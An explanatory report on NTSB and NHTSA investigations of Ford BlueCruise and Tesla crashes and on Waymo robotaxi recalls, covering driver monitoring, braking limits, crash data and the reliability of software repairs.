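The camera-based monitoring system in the Philadelphia driver's car recorded her as looking through the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before the crash, and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But an image from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her forearms resting on the steering wheel and her left hand around a dark object that resembles a phone.

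Investigators recreated her position in a stationary Mach-E, with a man in the driver's seat. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the system correctly recorded that he was looking towards the instruments. When he held a phone there, either upright or sideways, and looked at it, the system recorded that he was looking at the windscreen.

The camera faces the driver from below, so it can't see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, and a raised phone lies in nearly the same direction as the road.

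The test shows only that she could have used a phone without getting an alert. The man in the test was three inches taller than her, so his position may not have matched hers exactly. Investigators never obtained her phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but they wouldn't show use of most other apps. The NTSB therefore says only that phone use was likely.

A better camera system could recognise a raised phone, but it would still have trouble detecting when a driver watching the road is thinking about something else or expecting the car to brake. Some drivers in Volvo's test-track experiment had their eyes on the road until they hit the obstacle.

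### Why neither car braked

Two functions could have slowed the Fords. The first was adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that keeps a set speed and following distance. To avoid false braking, Ford designed it not to respond to stationary vehicles at high speed, a limit similar to that of the radar in the earlier example of the unlit car. The NTSB puts the threshold at 65 mph, while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts it at 62 mph. Both Fords were going faster than 65 mph. The owner's manual said that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but didn't mention this limit.

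The second function was automatic emergency braking, which had no such cut-off. It did require the camera and radar together to be highly confident that there was an obstacle. The Philadelphia car's records show how far it was from this:

| Time before impact | What the system had detected |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | A moving car, probably the one that swerved |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | No vehicle |
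| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with confidence 0 out of 5 |
| Last 0.2 seconds | The system requested a collision warning |

Emergency braking required a confidence level of 5. The camera never identified a threat, so the late detection probably came from the radar, which often picks up harmless stationary objects. Even if the warning sounded, it came too late to help. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored this information recorded nothing, so nobody knows whether the car detected the Honda.

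Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake in such conditions. The tests behind the safety ratings didn't cover those conditions either, so buyers could learn little from the ratings about how the Mach-E would brake at 70 mph in the dark. The car had done well in American and European tests with a stopped car ahead, but the emergency braking tests went up to only 25 mph in the United States and about 50 mph in Europe.

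The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what the braking system could handle. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped car at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to at least start braking at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. Citing an earlier study of rear-end crashes, it puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. But the standard doesn't require cars to slow down by any particular amount from speeds above 62 mph, so this benefit isn't guaranteed.

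### Alcohol, speed and over-reliance

The NTSB named over-reliance in the probable cause of both crashes. The evidence is stronger in the San Antonio crash. The driver knew the system well, was only about 5 mph over the limit, and showed no signs of intoxication when police checked him, although nobody took a blood sample. Twice within half a minute, he looked away for at least five seconds. At his speed, a car covers 167 metres in five seconds, and few people would risk looking away for that long while steering by hand.

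The NTSB thinks the navigation screen was the likely distraction, which fits the gaze data and what the driver told the police and Ford. Some doubt remains, because the NTSB requested the records of his second phone but never received them. A picture taken two seconds before the crash also seems to show his left eye closed and his right eye partly open, though investigators found no evidence that he was tired.

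Several causes overlap in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis, but the blood test doesn't show how recently. Either alcohol or phone use could explain why she didn't react, with or without automation.

Her speed made the crash harder to avoid. The Elantra was visible from at least 160 metres away if nothing blocked the view. At about 71 mph, a driver braking at 6 m/s² would have had a little over two seconds to notice it and start braking, compared with about six seconds at the 45 mph limit. The lower speed would also have been within the range covered by the European braking tests. The car that swerved may have hidden the Elantra for some of that time, but the stored data don't go back far enough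 to show for how long.

According to the car's records, the driver was already travelling at about 77 mph, with her eyes off the road, nearly two minutes before the crash, when BlueCruise was available but not active. Hands-free driving began only 86 seconds before impact, and the system allowed the speeding to continue. Ford offers a function that adjusts the car's speed to the limit, but BlueCruise works without it, and drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph over. Even with the function on, the car could have been travelling at 65 mph through the roadworks.

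The NTSB infers over-reliance because the driver had received an earlier alert and probably held her phone at the top of the steering wheel, which it thinks she did to avoid further alerts. But people also hold phones there in cars without a driver-monitoring camera. The NTSB also rules out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor, even though investigators could not interview her or find out how often she had used it. BlueCruise probably made it easier to hold a phone there, since she didn't have to steer. That supports the finding that over-reliance played some part, but there is no way to tell whether she would have crashed without BlueCruise.

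### Recommendations and replies

The NTSB asked Ford to make its cameras detect repeated short glances and raised phones, and to time alerts so that drivers look away from the road as briefly as possible. Drivers can currently turn off emergency braking, and the NTSB wants BlueCruise to work only when it is on. It also wants BlueCruise to limit speeding more strictly. These requests cover only new vehicles, so they wouldn't change the Mach-Es already on the road.

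The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, along with better crash data and automatic notice to the manufacturer after a serious crash. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds for these systems. BlueCruise works hands-free up to 80 mph, but drivers can set it as high as 113 mph if they keep their hands on the wheel. The NTSB also repeated its call for technology in all new vehicles that stops or limits drunk driving, which might have prevented the Philadelphia crash regardless of what the driver thought of BlueCruise.

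In letters dated 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) asked all three to reply within 90 days. Its past requests have had mixed results. In 2017 it asked for standard crash data on automated systems, but in 2025 NHTSA dropped a planned step towards a rule requiring such data. NHTSA also missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for a rule on drunk-driving technology. Europe has moved faster and has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

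Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford also pointed out that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This may well be true under SAE International's narrow definition of "failure", which excludes lapses caused by a system's design limits. But the NTSB listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause of the fatal San Antonio crash, and Ford's poor integration of speed control as a contributing cause of the one in Philadelphia.

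NHTSA has its own investigation, which could lead to a recall. It opened a preliminary evaluation in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. By then it had found two more collisions in which Mach-Es with BlueCruise hit stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, and two involving Fords with a similar hands-on system. It had also collected 2,004 non-crash reports about these and comparable Fords. Many drivers said they had to brake hard because cruise control didn't respond to a stopped or slow car. Their reports show the same limitation in cases where the driver was alert enough to deal with it. In June 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Ford for more information about the system.

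Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford told the regulator its safeguards had worked as designed and most incidents came from inattention or misuse. The two fatal crashes partly support this, since an attentive driver could probably have avoided at least the first. They also show that a safeguard working as designed can fail to detect inattention.

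### Tesla's Autopilot

Earlier NTSB investigations of Tesla crashes reached similar conclusions about drivers. Before a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Before another fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018, the driver was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB acknowledges that Ford's camera is an improvement on the steering-wheel sensor that Teslas relied on at the time.

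NHTSA examined Autopilot on a much larger scale. It began in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles, and closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little information. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have responded to | 211 |
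| The Tesla left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |

In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part. It concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

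The third group in the table involves drivers who wrongly think the car is steering, which is a different problem from inattention. A driver who nudges the wheel and doesn't notice that the steering assistance has switched off may still be paying some attention to the road. Clearer signals when the system switches off would help more with this than stricter camera monitoring.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on roads where Autopilot wasn't meant to be used, and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. When NHTSA closed the main investigation, it opened another into whether this remedy was adequate. It had learned of 20 crashes in updated cars, and part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse.

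Even a very good remedy would leave some crashes in a fleet of two million, so twenty crashes don't show that the update failed. To measure the update's effect, NHTSA would need to compare the number of similar crashes per mile, on similar roads, before and after it. The optional part of the update is easier to judge. The drivers most likely to misuse the system need a safeguard most, but they are probably also the most likely to turn it off.

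### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving focuses more on how well the car detects its surroundings. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. In 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

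Tesla's system relies on cameras, which work badly in fog and low sun. The car may be able to warn the driver early about fog, but low sun can appear suddenly at the top of a hill and dazzle both the driver and the cameras.

A software update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though the effect could have ranged from an earlier warning to no crash at all. This suggests that better software can address part of the problem. Tesla says that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) needs a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over, and that it doesn't make the car autonomous. That makes the driver responsible for watching the road, but it doesn't establish whether the car gives the driver enough warning when its cameras can't see.

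Without mileage figures for fog and glare, nine crashes also can't show that the system is worse than people in these conditions.

### When the first account is wrong

People often blame or clear the automation before anyone has examined the data. After a crash in Texas in 2026, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system with the accelerator. In such a case, the automation may have been on without controlling the speed, so investigators need to know what the driver did with the pedals as well as whether the system was active.

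Federal crash reports alone can't establish whether automation caused a crash, because the 30-second reporting rule also covers crashes in which the driver had already taken over. A news story that counts every report as a crash caused by automation will therefore overstate the number of those crashes.

Drivers' accounts can be wrong. The San Antonio driver told Ford he had definitely been paying attention, and the Philadelphia driver estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph. The Wall Street Journal describes a couple who said they were using BlueCruise when their Ford pickup sped up on an exit ramp near Toledo, hit a guardrail and rolled over. The husband, who was driving, said he had tapped the brakes. Their account alone can't establish whether the system caused the acceleration, but pedal and software data could. If those records confirm that it did, the fault would be very different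 from failing to detect a stopped car.

Such data may be missing or hard to get. The Philadelphia car stored only two seconds of the most useful information, and investigators needed Ford's help to read it. Without that help, they could not have confirmed that BlueCruise was on in either crash. European rules require new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. Such a record would have shown much more of both drives.

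### Causes without rates

An investigation can show how a crash happened and whether other cars have the same weakness. The phone test, for example, showed a mistake that any Mach-E with the same camera and software should make, and investigators needed only one crash to find this weakness. Investigators can also estimate what might have happened at a lower speed or with earlier braking, but they can be less sure what the driver would have done in an ordinary car.

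These investigations do not show how often crashes with a supervising driver happen. The NTSB chooses which crashes to investigate, and nobody investigates drives in which the driver looked up in time or the car stopped by itself. If over-reliance appears in every investigation of partial automation, this may partly be because investigators choose crashes in which the driver did not react.

Total counts of reported crashes are also hard to compare, because manufacturers find out about crashes in different ways. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford submitted 35 reports of crashes with partial automation, while Tesla submitted 2,439, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers. Tesla's cars often notify the company automatically, and these notifications were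 the source of 83% of its reports. Because of this, and because Tesla's systems may cover far more miles, the 70-to-1 ratio is almost no evidence of which company's system is safer.

A death rate for BlueCruise could be misleading. Ford says that people have driven more than half a billion miles with it, so the three deaths in these two crashes would come to about 0.6 per 100 million miles, little more than half the national average of 1.09 that RAND used. But hands-free BlueCruise works only on selected motorways and under supervision, so this comparison has the same weaknesses as Tesla's. With only two fatal crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles from chance alone. Ford has also reported a third fatal crash, involving a pickup with partial automation, and it might not know of others.

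## Recalls and failures of driverless vehicles

The NTSB took about two years to investigate the two Ford crashes. A robotaxi company can examine its failures much faster because it owns every car and the data each one records. Outsiders learn about these failures mainly through recalls. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify NHTSA, even if the defect has already been fixed. Waymo's recall covered software that sometimes failed to detect chains and gates, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. Waymo had updated every car months before it filed the recall.

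A recall usually leaves robotaxis on the road, but it publicly records what the software did wrong and what the company changed, so anyone can check whether the same failure happens again.

### Passing stopped school buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. Atlanta's school district reported six cases of Waymo cars driving past such buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's district documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

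NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about one incident involving a Waymo vehicle and a bus. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the Waymo came out of a side street, drove across the front of the bus close to children who were getting off, and turned left around it.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The software already had a function for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, and the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Each function was reasonable on its own, but together they sometimes caused the software to treat a Waymo waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and to drive on to clear the way.

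Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, after violations had become more frequent, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, when it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The August release can't have caused every case, since Atlanta's reports go back to May. Austin's district had counted a 20th violation by 5 December and said it came after the update, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

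NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs a later incident, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This failure had a different cause from the one in the recall, so an update to the car's priorities would not necessarily prevent it.

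In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a repair had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA was examining happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

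Both can be true. The 12 citations fell between 25 September and 14 November, about 1.65 a week. Dividing three by that rate, as in the calculation for deaths, gives about two weeks as the time without a citation that would show an improvement at 95% confidence. To show that the repair had prevented at least nine-tenths of citations, Waymo would have needed 18 weeks without one. It filed the recall about three weeks after finishing the update, and by then Austin had already reported another violation. There have been roughly 20 weeks of school since March, so the later changes have probably worked much better than the first one, provided that cameras and police still catch violations as often.

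Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the September 2025 incident an "edge case". Citations were rare per mile, at one per 1.2 million miles, when the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. But school buses run every weekday of term, and Waymo had already written software for them that did not fully fix the problem.

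STPA would have been a good way to look for this failure, because analysts using it examine when an action such as driving on becomes dangerous, and they can include the remote assistant as a controller who may be wrong. Replaying recorded school-bus stops with the new prediction software might also have exposed the change before its release, whereas a forecast based on crashes would have missed it.

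### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had good reason to expect trouble with closed lanes. In April 2024, one of its cars pulled over in a coned-off area near a Highway 101 ramp in San Francisco, and five more Waymos and some human drivers followed it in, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025, its engineering director Pierre Kreitmann said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, Baron reports.

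The incidents that led to the two recalls in 2026 were:

| Date | Incidents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Car passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | 3 | Closed-lane incidents |

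The spring figures come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn figures come from filing 26E086, as summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them, but the May incidents still happened in another state. Waymo said the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, said that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

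Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars. The new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made remote staff more able to help. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

In early November, three Waymos drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, but AutoSpies lists a group of three on 9 November, so there may have been two such groups.

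California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the latest incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections for those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too. On 19 November it filed a recall that AutoSpies puts at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo did not yet have a software fix, so the cars are staying off freeways.

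Waymo says that its cars entered closed lanes in unusual circumstances and that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). This is only limited evidence of safety. If each incident had an independent 24% chance of a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of no collisions in 11 incidents. The record therefore doesn't rule out a collision risk of nearly one in four per incident, and people may be working in those lanes.

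The incident counts don't establish that the June repair achieved nothing, although there were 13 in 38 days before it and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. The fleet had grown, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures the cars handled correctly. AutoSpies mentions no incidents in the 14 weeks between the return to freeways and 1 October. If there were none, a forecaster in September could reasonably have thought that the repair had worked. In that case, something changed afterwards, perhaps the roadworks or the software, and a forecast that assumed a constant rate would have missed it.

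The spring incidents were also not 13 separate tests, because they fell on only three days and the cars shared their software.

Waymo therefore knew about the problem with closed lanes and tried twice to fix it, without lasting success. Simulated roadworks could have revealed some of the failures, but only if they included the right arrangements of cones and signs. Fault injection partly avoids this difficulty, because engineers could delete a closure from the software's map and see whether the car still stayed out of the lane or at least slowed down.

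### Floodwater and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

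As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted driving the same day at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It also recalled 3,791 vehicles. SFist (2026) reports that two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

Waymo knew about floods, since its software could recognise one. It may have thought deep water on a fast road was too rare to need a full stop, though its reason isn't given in the filing. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would have been enough to raise the question of whether the car should stop, because "slows but does not stop" is an obvious failure to list for a car approaching deep water. The interim remedy then depended on Waymo predicting where floods would occur, which is a different and difficult forecasting problem.

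The other November recall, numbered 26E087, concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies describes the crash that led to it, on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the Waymo moved forward and crashed. Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished in early November.

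Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's first federal report of what appears to be the same crash, in Austin. The Waymo was travelling at 8 mph. Both vehicles needed towing, but nobody reported an injury. The report mentions the officers but not that the Waymo had lost sight of one of them. A researcher classifying the crash from this description would probably record a low-speed collision at a junction and miss the fault.

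The car obeyed the first hand signal, so Waymo had prepared for hand signals. But Waymo seems not to have foreseen that the instruction still applied while the officer was out of sight. STPA covers this failure under actions that stop too soon. Fault injection could also have found it, by deleting the officer from the software's model of the junction for a few seconds.

In both the flood incident and the school-bus behaviour that Waymo blamed on its August release, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so better sensors would not have prevented either. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images would have added little, and an uncertainty warning would have helped only if the planning software had low confidence in the response it selected.

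### When stopping or pulling over goes wrong

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo robotaxis stopped at around the same time and caused problems for others. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes the stops to the cars' inability to drive without working traffic lights.

Power cuts are not new, and drivers learn what to do at a dark signal, but the effect on a whole fleet was probably harder to foresee. Suppose that 300 cars each need remote help once an hour. That makes five requests a minute, and ten assistants can handle ten if each request takes a minute. If the lights fail and every car asks for help at a dark signal every three minutes, there are 100 requests a minute, ten times what the assistants can handle. Testing one car at one dark junction would not show this overload. A simulation of the whole fleet might,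 and so might a fault tree that treated the power cut as a common cause affecting both the cars and the demand for help.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise hit her and stopped, but caused the most serious harm when it then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her along the road. The crash damaged public confidence and helped end Cruise's driverless programme.

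Pulling over is normally sensible after a collision, but Cruise seems not to have planned for a person trapped under the car. Of the failures described here, this is the closest to a truly unknown situation. But an STPA team might well have thought of it by listing "pull over" as an action and asking when it would be dangerous. Driving more miles beforehand could not have helped much, because such a crash may not occur in many millions of miles.

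According to the NTSB, a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. A remote assistant who knows where the injured person is can avoid Cruise's mistake, but remote assistants also make mistakes, as the school-bus case in Austin shows.

### Tesla's robotaxis in school zones

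NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about Tesla robotaxis, an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. The petitioner supplied three video links. NHTSA lists four reports in total and no crashes, and on 9 October 2026 it began deciding whether to grant the petition.

This is an allegation, not a recall or a finding of a defect. Three videos can't show how often the cars speed, or whether the cause was a missed sign, the wrong timetable or a planned speed above the limit. But if the allegation is right, the cars sped in a familiar and common situation, since school zones have posted limits and regular hours. Tesla could find such a fault without sophisticated forecasting, by driving through a sample of zones when the lower limit applies and comparing the car's speed with the posted limit.

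### Recalls as evidence of a working safety process

Waymo calls its November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" (Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). This claim has considerable support. Waymo found the first known case of the school-bus fault through its own monitoring, and it updated every car within eight weeks of that case. Tesla, by contrast, recalled its cars more than two years after NHTSA began investigating Autopilot. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in states that had not ordered it to. Its recalls may be frequent partly because it looks for its own mistakes, and its average injury-crash rate remains far below that of human drivers.

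A recall shows only that a company has found a fault and intends to fix it. Waymo's repairs have often failed to last. Violations continued after the school-bus update. Cars entered closed lanes after the measures in April and again after the update in June, and they drove into floodwater after restrictions meant to prevent it. The hand-signal update is too recent to judge. Of the other five repairs, only the one for chains and gates has not been followed by another recall or reports of the same behaviour in the sources covered here.

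Four failures out of five overstates how often Waymo's repairs fail in general, because many of its successful changes never reach the news. Still, it shows that a fault may remain after every car has the update. Waymo can easily send new software to a whole fleet, but it also has to show that the repair covers the general problem and not only the version it has seen. The spring closures involved ramp signs in one city and cones in another, and a repair for the first did not prevent the second.

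Failed repairs also affect forecasts of reliability. Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars worse at waiting for school buses, though not necessarily more deadly. An assessor using the Bayesian method of Zhao and colleagues should therefore have a strong argument before being 99% certain that the next release is no worse. A less certain assessor would need far more miles of driving to show that the cars are reliable.

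NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a number missing from most public accounts. Twelve violations would be a failure rate of 1% in 1,200 encounters and 0.01% in 120,000. If Waymo published such counts before and after each update, outsiders could judge within months whether a repair worked, without waiting for somebody to get hurt.

### When nobody on board can step in

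If an update makes a driverless taxi more dangerous, the car's own safeguards, remote staff or the police have to protect people, or the company has to withdraw the fleet. Elliot Slade could see the construction signs and the police, but he was a passenger and had no part in the driving.

The police have few good options for a car that doesn't respond. On Interstate 280, several officers had to block a Waymo with their cruisers, and the Highway Patrol had no communication with the company about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). On the same freeway in August 2025, officers were turning traffic around during a grass fire, and a Waymo couldn't follow. An officer spent about half an hour moving it, according to The Machine Herald (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

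California's new rules require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and let officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). They should help when a car is blocking a street or more cars are heading toward a fire. But they are too slow for a car already in a closed lane, because at 65 mph it covers half a mile in 30 seconds.

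Many people whose safety depends on a driverless fleet never chose to rely on it. An owner who distrusts Full Self-Driving can leave it off, but a child getting off a bus or a road worker behind a line of cones has no such choice. Wilkins reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

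Withdrawing the fleet from freeways works quickly, but it also removes cars that would have driven safely. Passengers who relied on Waymo for freeway trips have to take surface streets or travel with a human driver. The IIHS comparison left out freeways, so it is unknown whether this makes them safer. Workers inside the freeway closures are clearly safer with the cars withdrawn until Waymo can show that its next repair works.
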